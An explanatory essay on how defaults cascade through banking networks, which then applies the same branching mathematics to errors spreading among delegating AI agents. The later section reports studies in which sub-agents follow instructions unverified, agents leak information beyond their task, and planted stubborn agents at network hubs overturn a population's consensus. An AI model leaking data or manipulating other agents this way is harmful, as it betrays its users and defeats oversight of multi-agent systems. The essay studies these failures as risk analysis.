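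The theorem also assumes that the averages of j² and k² stay bounded as the network grows. Real banking networks may violate this, because a few banks have very many links. Ritter reports that in such networks, even having no contagious links doesn't guarantee resilience. According to the 2016 slides, this is because a tiny initial share of failures grows into a large cascade if enough highly connected banks fail after a fixed number of their borrowers default, however many borrowers they have. For example, a node with thousands of suppliers and a threshold of 2 is in danger even when very few of its suppliers fail.

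### The test on 10,000 banks

In 2010 the United States had 7,969 federally insured institutions and the euro area had 8,350 banks and money market funds. Amini and colleagues simulated a network of 10,000 banks to test whether a limit theorem is accurate at that scale. They matched its distributions of links and loan sizes to those of the Brazilian interbank market in June 2007, gave every bank the same capital ratio, and let a random 0.1% of the banks default.

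They then compared the number of failures with the amplification formula at different capital ratios. The two agreed well, and both rose steeply once the capital ratio fell below the level at which R reaches 1. In a second experiment, only one bank defaulted at the start. The cascade was larger when that bank had more lenders, and the theory was most accurate for banks with the most lenders.

The test is encouraging because the simulated network was very uneven. One of its distributions had such a heavy tail that its average squared value would grow without limit in larger networks, which violates the theorem's assumption. But borrowers were still assigned at random, and the formula used the simulated network's own link counts and share of contagious links. The agreement therefore shows that the mathematics works for 10,000 nodes, but not that real banks choose their partners at random.

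Amini and colleagues also compared networks that had the same number of links but differed in how evenly links and loan sizes were distributed. The network where both were uneven amplified defaults most, and a plain random network with equal loans was the most resilient.

### When the loss depends on both ends of a link

Counting defaults works only if it doesn't matter which borrower failed. This holds in the configuration model because the size of each loan depends only on the lender, and borrowers are assigned at random. In reality, the size of a loan may depend on both banks, and Ritter shows that ignoring this can seriously understate the risk.

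Burkholz, Garas and Schweitzer (2015), in *How Damage Diversification Can Reduce Systemic Risk*, extend the calculation to such cases by tracking the size of losses as well as their number. They needed this to compare limits on what a node can lose with limits on the damage it can do. Links in their networks run both ways, so neighbours can harm each other, though not necessarily by the same amount. A node fails when its total loss reaches the amount it can bear. The new method is needed when a failed node with k neighbours causes each of them a loss of 1/k.

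The calculation repeats four steps:

1. Start with the current estimate of the chance that a neighbour with k links has failed. In the first round, only nodes that fail without any outside loss count.
2. Work out the distribution of the loss that one failed neighbour causes. The probability of a loss of 1/k is proportional to the share of nodes with k links, times k, times their chance of having failed.
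3. Combine the losses from n failed neighbours into a distribution of the total. This operation is a convolution: it adds up the probabilities of all combinations that give the same total.
4. Compare the total with the loss that a node can bear, average over the possible values of n, and so obtain new failure probabilities for each k.

The repetition ends when the probabilities stop changing. In step 4, a neighbour with k links has only k − 1 neighbours that could have caused it to fail, because the remaining link leads to the node being evaluated, which has not failed yet. To get the final cascade size, the calculation uses all k neighbours and averages over all nodes.

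An example shows why step 2 has to use the current failure probabilities. Suppose half of a node's potential neighbours are hubs with ten links, each of which causes the node a loss of 0.1 if it fails. The other half are small nodes with two links, each of which causes a loss of 0.5. If 60% of the hubs and 20% of the small nodes have failed, three quarters of the failed neighbours are hubs. Two failed neighbours then cause a total loss of 0.2 with probability 56%, 0.6 with probability 38% and 1.0 with probability 6%. A node that fails at a loss of 0.5 therefore has a 44% chance of failing when two of its neighbours have failed. If the calculation ignored the hubs' higher failure rate, it would treat half of the failed neighbours as small nodes and give 75% instead.

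Burkholz and colleagues tried this shortcut because it is much faster, but found that it missed the benefit of hubs that do little harm to each neighbour. On very uneven networks, it could reverse the conclusion about systemic risk. The full method is slow because the number of possible totals grows exponentially with n. To speed it up, they round losses to a fine grid and use the fast Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into ordinary multiplication.

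The results matched simulations on random networks of 1,000 nodes with about eight links each, averaged over 2,000 runs. Networks with very unevenly distributed links were harder to match. The theoretical distribution for infinite size averaged only 1.36 links per node, while the simulated networks of 1,000 nodes tended to have more and collapsed more suddenly. Burkholz and colleagues reproduced those collapses by using the simulated networks' own link distribution in the calculation, but they suggest a network might need ten million nodes to come close to the theoretical distribution.

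Burkholz and Schweitzer later simplified the method by giving every neighbour a loss distribution, with a loss of zero if it has not failed. The total loss for a node with k neighbours is then the sum of k independent losses, so the method no longer needs a separate calculation for each number of failed neighbours. Their version also follows the cascade round by round, and it covers one-way dependence by setting the weight in the other direction to zero.

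## Why can spreading exposure raise the risk of a cascade among banks?

A bank that spreads its lending across more borrowers loses less when any one of them defaults, but it has more borrowers that could default. For the banking system as a whole, the second effect can outweigh the first, and the formula for R shows when.

### Smaller losses, more paths

Suppose every bank lends the same total amount to other banks, splits it equally among its borrowers, and fails once it loses 18% of that amount. This threshold is a tolerance of 0.18. If a borrower defaults, none of its loan is repaid. One default therefore makes a bank with five borrowers lose 20% of its loans and fail, while a bank with six loses 16.7% and survives. Any bank with five borrowers or fewer is vulnerable to a single default.

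Suppose also that loans connect banks at random, with an average of z borrowers and z lenders per bank. Both numbers are then approximately Poisson and independent of each other, and the formula for R reduces to

R = z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 4).

The first factor is the average number of lenders a default hits. The second is the chance that such a lender is vulnerable. The lender already has the defaulted borrower, so it is vulnerable if it has at most four other borrowers.

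| Average number of borrowers, z | Chance that a lender is vulnerable | R | Chance that one default starts a large cascade | Share of banks that then fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 1.0 | 0% | – |
| 2 | 95% | 1.9 | 77% | 80% |
| 3 | 82% | 2.4 | 89% | 94% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 84% | 99% |
| 7 | 17% | 1.2 | 33% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 10% | 0.8 | 0% | – |

The equation C = 1 − e^(−RC) gives the chance of a large cascade, and the fixed-point equation for π gives its size.

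At first, spreading exposure raises the risk of a cascade. Going from one borrower to three triples the number of lenders that each default hits, while the chance that a lender is vulnerable falls only from nearly 100% to 82%. R peaks at about 2.5 when z is 3.6. After that, vulnerability falls faster than the number of links grows, and R drops below 1 at about z = 7.5. The range of z in which R exceeds 1, here from about 1 to 7.5, is the contagion window.

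The size of a large cascade keeps rising throughout the window. At z = 7, only 30% of banks are vulnerable to a single default. If only those banks could fail, a large cascade would stop at 12% of the system. But once 12% have failed, a bank with eight borrowers has a 24% chance that at least two of them have defaulted, which is enough to ruin it. Its failure adds to its lenders' losses, and eventually almost every bank fails.

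Banks are therefore safer at z = 7 than at z = 2 if the aim is to reduce expected losses, but not if it is to have some banks survive a large cascade. The expected share of banks lost per initial default is 61% at z = 2 and 33% at z = 7. But when a large cascade occurs, a fifth of the banks survive at z = 2, and only one in a thousand at z = 7.

Near the upper end of the window, cascades depend on the minority of banks that are poorly diversified. If every bank had exactly six borrowers, a single default would cause no other bank to fail, and R would be 0. If the number of borrowers varies at random around an average of six, R is 1.7.

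### Robust yet fragile

The tolerance of 0.18 comes from *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), where the nodes are people choosing between two options. A person might adopt a new technology once a certain share of their contacts has done so. Watts wanted to explain why a system can absorb many shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different.

He simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, switching one random node at the start. The links run both ways, so a node with few suppliers also has few dependants, and one of its links leads back to the node that passed on the change. The formula therefore becomes R = z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ 3), and the window closes at about z = 5.8 instead of 7.5.

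Near the lower end of the window, cascades stop because there are too few links to spread them further, and their sizes follow the power law with exponent 3/2 that is typical of branching processes at R = 1. Near the upper end, they stop because too few nodes are vulnerable. In 1,000 trials with 1,000 nodes and z = 6.14, one cascade spread through the whole system and the others stayed small. Watts calls this behaviour "robust yet fragile". Until the large cascade happens, the system's record looks just like that of a stable system.

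*Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) adapted the model to banks by adding balance sheets and one-way links. Its standard case has 1,000 identical banks. Loans to other banks make up 20% of each bank's assets and capital equals 4% of assets, so the tolerance relative to those loans is 0.2. For each z, Gai and Kapadia drew 1,000 random networks, wiped out one bank's outside assets in each, and counted the result as contagion if more than 5% of banks failed.

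Contagion was most frequent when z was between 3 and 4, occurring in about 80% of draws. For each value of z above 8, it occurred in at most five of 1,000 draws, but every bank failed when it did.

The pattern persisted in variations of the model. When banks held less capital, the window widened and contagion became more frequent. Contagion was rarer when lenders recovered part of their money. It was more extensive when failed banks' asset sales pushed down prices. The window remained in both cases.

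The result depends heavily on the assumption that a bank's total lending stays the same when it adds borrowers. If lending grows more slowly than the number of borrowers, the window is wider but still closes. If it grows in proportion, each loan stays the same size, so extra borrowers add paths for losses to spread without making any loss smaller. If it grows faster than the number of borrowers, banks become more vulnerable with every borrower they add. Gai and Kapadia consider this last case implausible for banks.

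Gai and Kapadia suspect that real banking systems sit near or above the upper end of the window, because contagious crises are rare in developed countries and one study of payments between banks found an average of 15 links. In the later version of their paper, *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), they argue that the system's resilience before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future robustness.

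Above the window, where R is below 1, more diversification protects the system against moderate shocks, but enough simultaneous defaults can still bring down practically every bank. In the worked example, slightly more than 0.05% of banks (about one in 2,000) must default at once for this to happen at z = 8, and about 1% at z = 12. As z grows further, the share needed approaches the tolerance of 18%.

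Real banks also differ in size and in how many partners they have. Caccioli, Catanach and Farmer (2011), in *Heterogeneity, correlations and financial contagion*, added both differences to the Gai-Kapadia model. When a few banks had very many links, the failure of a random bank was less likely to spread, but the failure of the best-connected bank was more likely to. When banks differed in size, failures could spread over a wider range of connectivity, because even a bank with many borrowers could depend heavily on one large borrower.

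They also tried raising the capital of one bank in twenty from 4% to 6% of assets. Giving the extra capital to the best-connected banks worked no better than choosing banks at random, because well-connected banks tend to fail late in a cascade. In densely connected systems, giving it to the largest banks cut the chance of contagion by more than half compared with a random choice.

### Limiting damage instead of exposure

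Exposure diversification limits how much a bank can lose, but not how much its own failure costs others. Burkholz and colleagues compared it with damage diversification, which does the opposite. In their networks links run both ways, and the two rules differ in what a failure costs:

- Under exposure diversification, a node with k neighbours loses 1/k for each neighbour that fails. Its possible losses add up to 1.
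- Under damage diversification, a failing node with k neighbours costs each of them 1/k. The damage it can do adds up to 1.

The rules are identical if all nodes have the same number of neighbours, but they differ when some nodes are hubs, with many more links than others.

In a simple example, a hub has ten neighbours that have no other links, and every node fails once it has lost 0.5. Under exposure diversification, if the hub fails, each small node loses 1, so all eleven nodes fail. If a small node fails, the hub loses only 0.1 and survives. Under damage diversification, if the hub fails, each small node loses only 0.1, so they all survive. But a small node has just one neighbour, so if it fails, the hub loses 1 and fails too, and the cascade stops at those two nodes.

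If each node is equally likely to fail first, the average cascade size in this small network is about 1.9 under both rules, but the worst case shrinks from eleven failures to two. A small node's chance of failing also falls, from 2 in 11 to 1 in 11, while the hub's rises from 1 in 11 to certainty.

Burkholz and colleagues compared the rules on two kinds of network. Poisson networks had about eight links per node. In the other kind, the number of links followed a power law with exponent 3, so most nodes had one link and a few had up to 200. They drew tolerances from a normal distribution and varied its mean and standard deviation between 0 and 1. Nodes with a tolerance of zero or less were the seeds, which failed at the start. With a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 2.3% of nodes are seeds.

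Damage diversification produced smaller cascades almost everywhere, except in a narrow range of settings on the Poisson networks, at the border between small cascades and near-total collapse. The change at that border was abrupt. With a mean tolerance below about 0.4, slightly more variation in tolerance could turn a negligible cascade into an almost complete one. The change was gradual on the power-law networks.

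Diversifying every node more did not generally make the system safer. Under either rule, large cascades were a greater risk in a fully connected network, where diversification is at its maximum, than in the power-law networks. Sparseness probably explains much of this difference, since the power-law networks were very sparse and equally sparse Poisson networks gave similar results. The comparison therefore doesn't show that hubs are protective.

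### When well-connected nodes are more likely to fail

Spreading exposure across many neighbours makes a hub safer than less connected nodes only while failures are fairly rare. Suppose a node fails if at least half its neighbours do, and each neighbour fails independently with probability 0.4. A node with one neighbour then fails 40% of the time, and a node with 21 neighbours fails only 17% of the time. If the neighbours' failure probability rises to 0.6, the node with one neighbour fails 60% of the time and the node with 21 fails 83% of the time.

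Having many partners protects a bank when one of them fails, but not in a crisis that affects most of them. A hub has many neighbours, so the share of them that fails is usually close to the average. The hub is therefore well protected when that average is below its tolerance, and almost certain to fail when it is above. In the calculations of Burkholz and colleagues, hubs became more likely to fail than less connected nodes once a neighbour's failure probability exceeded a level close to the mean tolerance.

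Under damage diversification, hubs are always more likely to fail than other nodes, because each additional neighbour adds a possible loss without reducing the existing ones. Nodes with few links benefit the most, since a failing hub does little harm to each of its neighbours.

Damage diversification gives nodes less reason to become hubs, unless extra links bring some other benefit, such as higher profits in normal times. For banks, it would mean a limit on how much each institution may owe. Well-connected banks are unlikely to adopt such a limit voluntarily, because they would have to accept more risk.

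### Why economists' models disagree

Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale reached a more favourable view of diversification in 2000. In their model, as described in the review *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016), four banks in different regions hold deposits with one another as insurance against local surges in withdrawals. If the banks form a ring, the loss from the first failure falls on one other bank and may bring it down. If every bank is linked to every other, the loss is divided among three, so only a larger shock can spread.

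The favourable result comes from dividing a limited loss more finely, in a system where links don't change how anyone behaves. Two related models drop the second part of that assumption and reach the opposite ranking:

- Freixas, Parigi and Rochet let depositors decide whether to leave their money in a bank. An insolvent bank in a ring can pass more of its losses on to other banks, so its depositors are less likely to run.
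- Brusco and Castiglionesi let banks choose how much risk to take. Banks that are insured by their links invest more recklessly, and additional links let bad investments at one bank harm more of the others.

The size of the shock also matters. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, a 2015 paper by Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi, finds that dense networks are more stable when shocks are small but more fragile when shocks are large.

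In an example with ten banks, each has capital of 1, and one suffers a loss that exceeds its capital by 5. If that bank owes equal amounts to the other nine, each loses 0.56 and survives, but if it owes everything to a single lender, that lender fails too. If the loss instead exceeds the bank's capital by 12, each of nine equal lenders loses 1.33, and all ten banks fail. With a single lender, only two banks fail, and creditors outside the banking system bear the rest of the loss.

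This result holds only if a failed bank passes its actual shortfall on to its lenders, so that a larger shock harms them more. In the Gai-Kapadia model, a default always wipes out the whole loan, so the number of banks that default at the start matters more than the size of the original loss.

Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2014) distinguish two kinds of connectedness among organisations that own shares in one another. Diversification is the number of others that an organisation depends on, and integration is how much of its value depends on them. Raising either can first increase and then reduce the extent of cascades. More diversification initially connects the network, but later makes each failure less harmful to others. More integration exposes an organisation more to others' failures but less to its own bad investments, which makes a first failure less likely.

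In the model of Elliott and colleagues, cascades occur because an organisation's value drops abruptly when it falls below a critical level. Without this extra loss, the network would spread losses but not amplify them. Chong and Klüppelberg (2017), in *Contagion in financial systems*, note that Elliott and colleagues reach the same qualitative conclusion as Acemoglu and colleagues, although the first model links organisations through shares and the second through debts.

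Stefano Battiston, Joseph Stiglitz and others argued in 2012 that a moderate number of links between banks can be the safest. They assume that when a bank weakens, its partners react in ways that weaken it further, for example by demanding better terms. With more partners, a bank suffers fewer severe losses but more small ones that can set off this feedback. Without the feedback, diversification makes default less likely in their model. Their result is the reverse of the contagion window, where a moderate number of links is the most dangerous.

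### How much contagion do direct loans cause?

Losses on loans between banks may not cause much contagion in practice. Caccioli (2025), in *Understanding Financial Contagion*, reports that researchers who run threshold models like Gai and Kapadia's on data from many national banking systems typically find little contagion.

Some of this evidence still fits the robust-yet-fragile pattern. According to Gai and Kapadia, few Italian banks could start a cascade, but the worst cases affected large parts of the system. In an estimated network that linked every Italian bank to every other, contagion was less likely than in the real network, but the worst cases spread further. A study of Austria also found that contagion was rare but widespread when it occurred. Gaps in the data could hide contagion. Banks generally reported their loans for one day per quarter and left out loans made and repaid within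 a day, and national regulators rarely saw what foreign banks had lent to domestic ones.

Glasserman and Young give an upper limit on the harm that links between banks can do. The limit depends on β, the share of each bank's debts that it owes to other banks. When a bank fails, other banks bear that share of its creditors' losses, and the rest falls outside the banking system. Glasserman and Young estimated a median β of 0.12 and a maximum of 0.43 among 90 large European banks.

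If all banks have the same outside assets and the same probability δ of failing from their own losses, links between them increase expected losses by at most a fraction δ/(1 − β) over the same banks without links, where β is the highest value among the banks. For δ = 1% and β = 0.43, the increase is at most about 1.8%. This limit holds even when the banks' outside losses are correlated.

This limit assumes that bankruptcy itself destroys no value. If each euro of shortfall destroys another euro, the limit rises from 1.8% to 7.1%, and if it destroys more than about 1.3 euros, the formula no longer gives a limit. Bankruptcy can be costly. Lehman Brothers' creditors recovered only 28% of what they were owed, although some of that loss arose before the bankruptcy. The limit is also on average losses, so it doesn't rule out a very rare collapse of the whole system.

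The 2008 crisis doesn't show whether spreading exposure makes a cascade among banks more likely. Glasserman and Young consider the failure of the insurer AIG the closest example of a default cascade, but the US government paid AIG's debts before the banks it owed took the losses. After Lehman's bankruptcy, the main problem looked more like a run, with lenders withdrawing short-term funding.

Banks that don't lend to each other can still harm one another, if one bank's forced sales lower the price of assets that others hold. Caccioli, Shrestha and colleagues (2012), in *Stability analysis of financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, write that many believe this was the main channel of contagion in the crisis. They found a contagion window for this channel too, but only if banks had borrowed enough relative to their capital. As those banks spread their money over more assets, large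 cascades first became possible and then disappeared.

Advice based on how failures spread through loans can be wrong for failures that spread through shared assets. When some banks are much better diversified than others, a random failure is less likely to spread through loans. But Banwo, Caccioli and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Heterogeneity on Financial Contagion Due to Overlapping Portfolios*, found that it is more likely to spread through shared assets, because poorly diversified banks sell large amounts of the few assets they hold.

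### When the claim is true

Spreading exposure does not always raise the risk of a cascade. For a large random network with Poisson links, equal loan shares, fixed total lending and no recovery after default, the conditions are exact. Let m be the largest number of borrowers with which a bank still fails after one default, which is 5 at a tolerance of 0.18. Then

R = z × P(Poisson(z) ≤ m − 1).

Adding borrowers raises R as long as

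P(Poisson(z) ≤ m − 1) > z × P(Poisson(z) = m − 1).

The left side is the gain in R from additional paths, and the right side is the reduction from having fewer vulnerable banks. At m = 5, the two are equal at about z = 3.6. Below that value, spreading exposure raises the chance that one default starts a large cascade, provided R is above 1. Above it, spreading exposure lowers that chance, but any large cascade reaches more of the system as z rises, until the window closes.

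A window exists only if m is at least 3, meaning that losing a third of its interbank loans is enough to make a bank fail. If m is 2, R never exceeds 0.84, so an isolated default can't start a large cascade, however many borrowers banks have.

The answer also depends on the other assumptions. If total lending grows at least in proportion to the number of borrowers, spreading exposure raises R at every z. If a failed bank passes on only its actual shortfall, a denser network is worse when the shock is larger than the banks' combined capital can absorb, and better when the shock is small enough for each lender to survive its share.

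## When does spreading delegation make a cascade of AI failures more likely?

The contagion window exists because a bank that adds borrowers makes each of its loans smaller. An agent, however, can add suppliers and still rely just as much on each one. Whether spreading delegation makes a cascade more likely therefore depends on how much harm one faulty supplier can do to an agent that has many.

### Loans, tasks and trust

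A loan limits the lender's loss in advance to the amount lent. If a borrower owes 100 million in equal shares to twenty lenders, its default costs them at most 100 million in total, or 5 million each.

Sending a false statement to more agents doesn't reduce the error each one receives, as it would if they were dividing a fixed total. If a forecasting agent sends a wrong number to twenty agents that depend on it, each receives the whole error.

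The size of a single error has no upper limit either. In the invented factory, the forecast was ten times too high. If the procurement agent had averaged it with nine correct forecasts of 10,500 units, the average would still have been 19,950 units, almost double the true figure. The agent would have needed fifty forecasts in total to keep the average within 18% of the truth, whereas a bank with a tolerance of 0.18 needs only six equal borrowers to survive one default. If the agent had used the median instead of the average, three forecasts would have been enough.

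Trust also differs from lending because an agent can fully trust ten suppliers at once, while a bank with a fixed amount to lend must lend less to each borrower when it adds more. Agents often give full trust by default. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that sub-agents typically carry out an orchestrator's instructions without independently verifying them.

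*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) compares agents at low, default and high levels of trust in each other. Agents with more trust disclosed more information beyond what the task required, and some disclosure occurred even at low trust. The experiment measured leaks rather than errors, but raising trust had much the same effect as raising the transmission probability q would have in a cascade.

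Errors can also be shorter-lived than defaults. In the model of Amini and colleagues, a bank that has defaulted stays in default. An AI agent can correct a mistake, and if it does so within an hour, the mistake reaches only the dependants that used the output during that hour. But a mistake may be harder to notice than a default, which is usually public, because a faulty output may look exactly like a sound one.

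Many errors are also partial. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that an agent may reject, revise or adopt misleading information. They run the same task with and without a planted error and score how much each agent's inputs and outputs differ between the runs, from 0 to 1. They use these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes on a discrepancy, then combine the estimates along all paths through the workflow to predict how much a planted error would change the final output. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured changes. For a small team with a known workflow, this method is more informative than counting agents as failed or sound. The branching number R is a coarser measure, suited to large networks whose exact links are unknown.

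### Checking instead of capital

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, examine which parts of bank risk management carry over to AI agents. They find that much of the organisational side does, such as keeping a register of models and having separate teams build, oversee and audit them.

The standard formula for expected credit loss multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee use the same form for an agent, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning everything the action can reach. They warn against multiplying the averages of these three factors, because one attack can make a harmful action more likely, hide it from detection and widen the agent's access at the same time.

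Bank capital, however, has no equivalent for AI agents. Capital works for banks because money can cover a financial loss wherever it arises. An agent may leak customer records, send a wrong payment and break a regulation in the same session, and there is no agreed common scale for measuring these harms. The protections aren't interchangeable either, since more human review doesn't make an action reversible. No reserve can undo a data leak, so Nagaraj and Lee argue that the only protection against irreversible harm is to prevent the action that would cause it.

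An agent has checking and correction in place of capital. Nagaraj and Lee define recoverability as the chance of detecting harm in time, multiplied by the chance of repairing it once detected. The same product can give the share of faulty inputs that an agent stops. If an agent notices 80% of them and repairs 87.5% of those it notices, it stops 70%. The other 30% get through, so q = 0.3.

Capital absorbs every loss up to a certain size, and each loss uses some of it up. A bank that splits its loans equally among twenty borrowers can therefore absorb a single default if its tolerance is 0.18. An agent's check can miss a fault of any size, and adding suppliers doesn't make it more accurate. If the check misses 30% of faults, an agent with twenty suppliers is as vulnerable to each faulty supplier as an agent with two.

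The quality of checking depends on the work. Reid and colleagues (2026) note that errors in software surface quickly because programs can test the output. Checking legal work requires the judgement of a qualified practitioner, and a long-range plan has no correct answer to compare it with, so early errors compound at every later step. Therefore, q is probably lower in coding than in law or planning. The 0.3 figure is only an illustration, and measured rates vary widely.

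### A criterion for agents

The criterion that follows is a derivation from the banking formula, not an established result about AI agents. In the formula of Amini and colleagues, the response function f(j), the chance that one faulty supplier brings down an agent with j of them, replaces the share of contagious links:

R = E[jk f(j)] / E[k],

where E stands for the average over all agents.

If the number of suppliers is independent of the number of dependants, the average in the numerator splits into E[k] × E[j f(j)], and the formula becomes

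R = E[j f(j)].

Spreading delegation over more suppliers therefore raises R where j f(j) grows with j. Normally f(j) falls as j rises, because each supplier matters less, but R goes down only if f(j) falls faster than 1/j. Suppose one faulty supplier brings down an agent with two suppliers 30% of the time. With four suppliers, that figure has to be below 15% for R to fall, because each agent has twice as many suppliers through which a failure can reach it.

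If j f(j) rises and then falls, the outcome depends on how many agents are on each side of the peak. Like the branching estimate, the criterion assumes a large network with few short loops, independent faults and few failures so far.

Four possible response functions give very different results. In this table, the numbers of suppliers and dependants are independent and Poisson, both with an average of z:

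| What it takes to bring an agent down | f(j) | R at z = 2 | R at z = 4 | R at z = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 18% of its input is faulty | 1 if j ≤ 5, otherwise 0 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Any one faulty input that its check misses | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| A faulty input whose influence shrinks with j | 0.3/j | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Two faulty inputs that agree, or one if it has no other | 1 if j = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.003 |

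### Tolerating a share of faulty input

With a tolerance of 18%, j f(j) rises to 5 and then drops to zero, which reproduces the contagion window for banks. An agent could behave this way if it weighs many inputs equally and goes wrong only when enough of them are bad. One example is an agent that judges market mood from news reports.

*Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) uses a rule of this type, in which an agent adopts a behaviour once the combined influence of its active peers exceeds a threshold. The paper contrasts this with disease, where a single contact may be enough to pass it on.

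*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) gives the rule some experimental support. Baumann and Starnini told Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, how many of the accounts it followed had supported a political post, then asked whether it would share the post too, repeating each question 200 times. The measured probability of sharing is the same kind of response function, although sharing a post isn't a failure.

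When one of three contacts had shared a post, the model shared a post on gun rights 82% of the time and each of three other posts at most 23% of the time. When two of ten contacts had shared, it shared each post at most 1% of the time, and one sharer among ten would presumably have had no more effect. For the gun-rights post, j f(j) is therefore about 2.5 with three contacts and at most about 0.1 with ten.

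In the simulated networks, links run both ways, so one of an agent's three links leads back to the account that passed on the post, and only two can spread it further. The relevant figures are therefore 1.6 for the gun-rights post and below 0.5 for the others. On a sparse network with an average of two links, the gun-rights post was indeed the only one whose reach jumped, spreading to 73% of agents once about 1.6% shared it at the start. The reach of the other posts grew smoothly with the number of initial sharers.

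However, the fraction of contacts needed to sway the model was smaller when it had more contacts. About 30% had to share before the model was more likely than not to do the same when it had 20 contacts, compared with about 10% when it had 152. Agents with many contacts are thus hard to sway with one message but easier to sway with a given percentage of their contacts. The agents had instructions to maximise engagement, which is a poor substitute for checking whether a statement is true, so these values shouldn't be applied to errors in delegated work.

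### When one faulty input is enough

If each faulty input brings an agent down with the same probability q, then j f(j) = qj and R = qz. With q = 0.3, R rises from 0.6 at z = 2 to 1.2 at z = 4 and 2.4 at z = 8. At z = 2, a cascade averages 2.5 failures and always dies out. At z = 4, a seed has a 31% chance of starting a large cascade, and a large cascade brings down 31% of agents. At z = 8, both figures are 88%.

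If the check misses 30% of faults, R passes 1 when z = 1/q, or about 3.3 suppliers per agent, and adding more suppliers never makes the network safe again. Better checking raises this limit but doesn't remove it. If the check misses only 10% of faults, R passes 1 at ten suppliers. This resembles the banking case in which total lending grows in proportion to the number of borrowers.

A shared message board is an extreme case because every agent depends on every other. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of the security of AI trading systems, examines StockAgent, a simulated market with a forum where every agent reads every post. In a forum with n agents, R = q(n − 1), so R stays the same if q falls tenfold but each post reaches ten times as many readers. According to the study, even the most resistant model it considers would cross the threshold once the forum had more than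 ten agents.

### When more suppliers dilute each fault

If the effect of one faulty supplier is inversely proportional to the number of suppliers j, then f(j) = q/j and j f(j) stays at q. R is then q times the share of agents that have at least one supplier. It rises from 0.26 at z = 2 to 0.30 at z = 8, so spreading delegation makes little difference.

This happens when an agent receives several versions of the same work and picks one at random. With j versions, it picks the faulty one with probability 1/j, then fails to notice the fault with probability q. If it compares the versions and tends to choose the better one, f(j) falls faster than 1/j and extra suppliers reduce R. In Li and colleagues' text-conversion task, the main agent made an informed choice when it kept the newer of two versions.

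Cascades can grow much larger even when R barely changes. If agents pick at random and never check, q = 1 and R is 0.86 at z = 2, 0.98 at z = 4 and 0.9997 at z = 8. R never exceeds 1, but in a large enough network the average cascade grows from 7 failures to 55 and then to almost 3,000. This happens because chains of copying end only at agents without suppliers, which become rare as z rises.

### When two inputs must agree

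An agent can refuse to act on a claim until two suppliers independently report it. One faulty supplier then can't make the agent fail unless the agent has no other supplier. R equals the share of agents with exactly one supplier, z e^(−z), which is never more than 0.37. Single faults therefore die out at any z, and they almost never spread when z is large. This assumes that an agent can resolve disagreements between suppliers. If it has two and they disagree, it knows only that one is wrong, so it has to redo the work or get a third opinion.

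Several simultaneous faults can still bring the system down. If a small share π of agents has failed, the chance that an agent has two or more failed suppliers is about (zπ)²/2. Starting from an initial share ε, the cascade stops where

π = ε + (zπ)²/2.

This equation has a solution only if ε is at most 1/(2z²). If the initial shock is larger, failures spread until most agents have failed. Under the full equation for π, which also includes agents with a single supplier, the critical share is 3.4% for z = 4 and 0.9% for z = 8. Above that share, about 97% of agents fail at z = 4 and almost all of them at z = 8.

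Doubling the number of suppliers makes single faults less dangerous but makes the system about four times easier to tip, because an agent with eight suppliers is more likely to have two faulty ones than an agent with four. If the agent requires a majority instead of any two matching reports, the number of faults it can withstand grows with the number of suppliers, and in a densely connected network the critical share approaches one half.

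These critical shares assume that any two faulty suppliers agree with each other. Independent mistakes often differ, so it would usually take more of them to set off a cascade. But mistakes with a common source agree, as the planning agent's two inputs did in the factory. Agents built on the same model may also make matching mistakes even if they never interact.

The position of the faulty agents matters as much as their number. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 agents that met in pairs and scored points when both chose the same word. The agents chose words using response patterns that Flint and others had earlier extracted from four language models. Once the population had settled on one word, Passaro and colleagues added agents that always used the other.

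On the most uneven network tested, agents that never change their answer could overturn the convention when they made up a median of 16% of all agents and were placed at random. The median was 3% when they occupied the hubs and 35% when they occupied the nodes with the fewest links. These agents are more persistent than ordinary errors, so the percentages fit a deliberate attack better than an accident.

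### Splitting, replication, briefs and results

These response functions correspond to different ways of organising work. If a main agent splits a task and needs every part, one faulty part is enough to make it fail unless it catches the fault, and q is the chance that it doesn't. If it gives the same task to several agents and takes a majority vote, it can tolerate faults in a minority of the answers. If it instead picks one answer at random, each faulty answer is less likely to be used when there are more answers to pick from.

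A sub-agent, however, usually gets its brief from a single main agent, so it has j = 1 and no second brief to compare. Adding sub-agents raises the main agent's k but doesn't give any sub-agent another supplier.

Consider a hierarchy in which one main agent briefs a number of sub-agents, each of which briefs the same number of its own. Suppose faults travel only downwards, with q = 0.3:

| Sub-agents per agent | Agents in total | Further failures if the top agent fails first | Average cascade size if a random agent fails first |
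|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 73 | 8.2 | 1.4 |

Giving each agent more sub-agents hardly changes the average size of a cascade, because most agents are at the bottom of the hierarchy and brief nobody. The average can't exceed 1/(1 − q), which is 1.43 here, no matter how wide the hierarchy is. But a fault at the top, though rare, causes a much larger cascade in a wider hierarchy.

Results travel up the same hierarchy, and each sub-agent reports to only one main agent. A faulty result can therefore cause at most one other agent to fail at each level, so R can't exceed q. Splitting the work among more sub-agents still makes a wrong final output more likely, because it adds possible seeds, not because each one spreads further.

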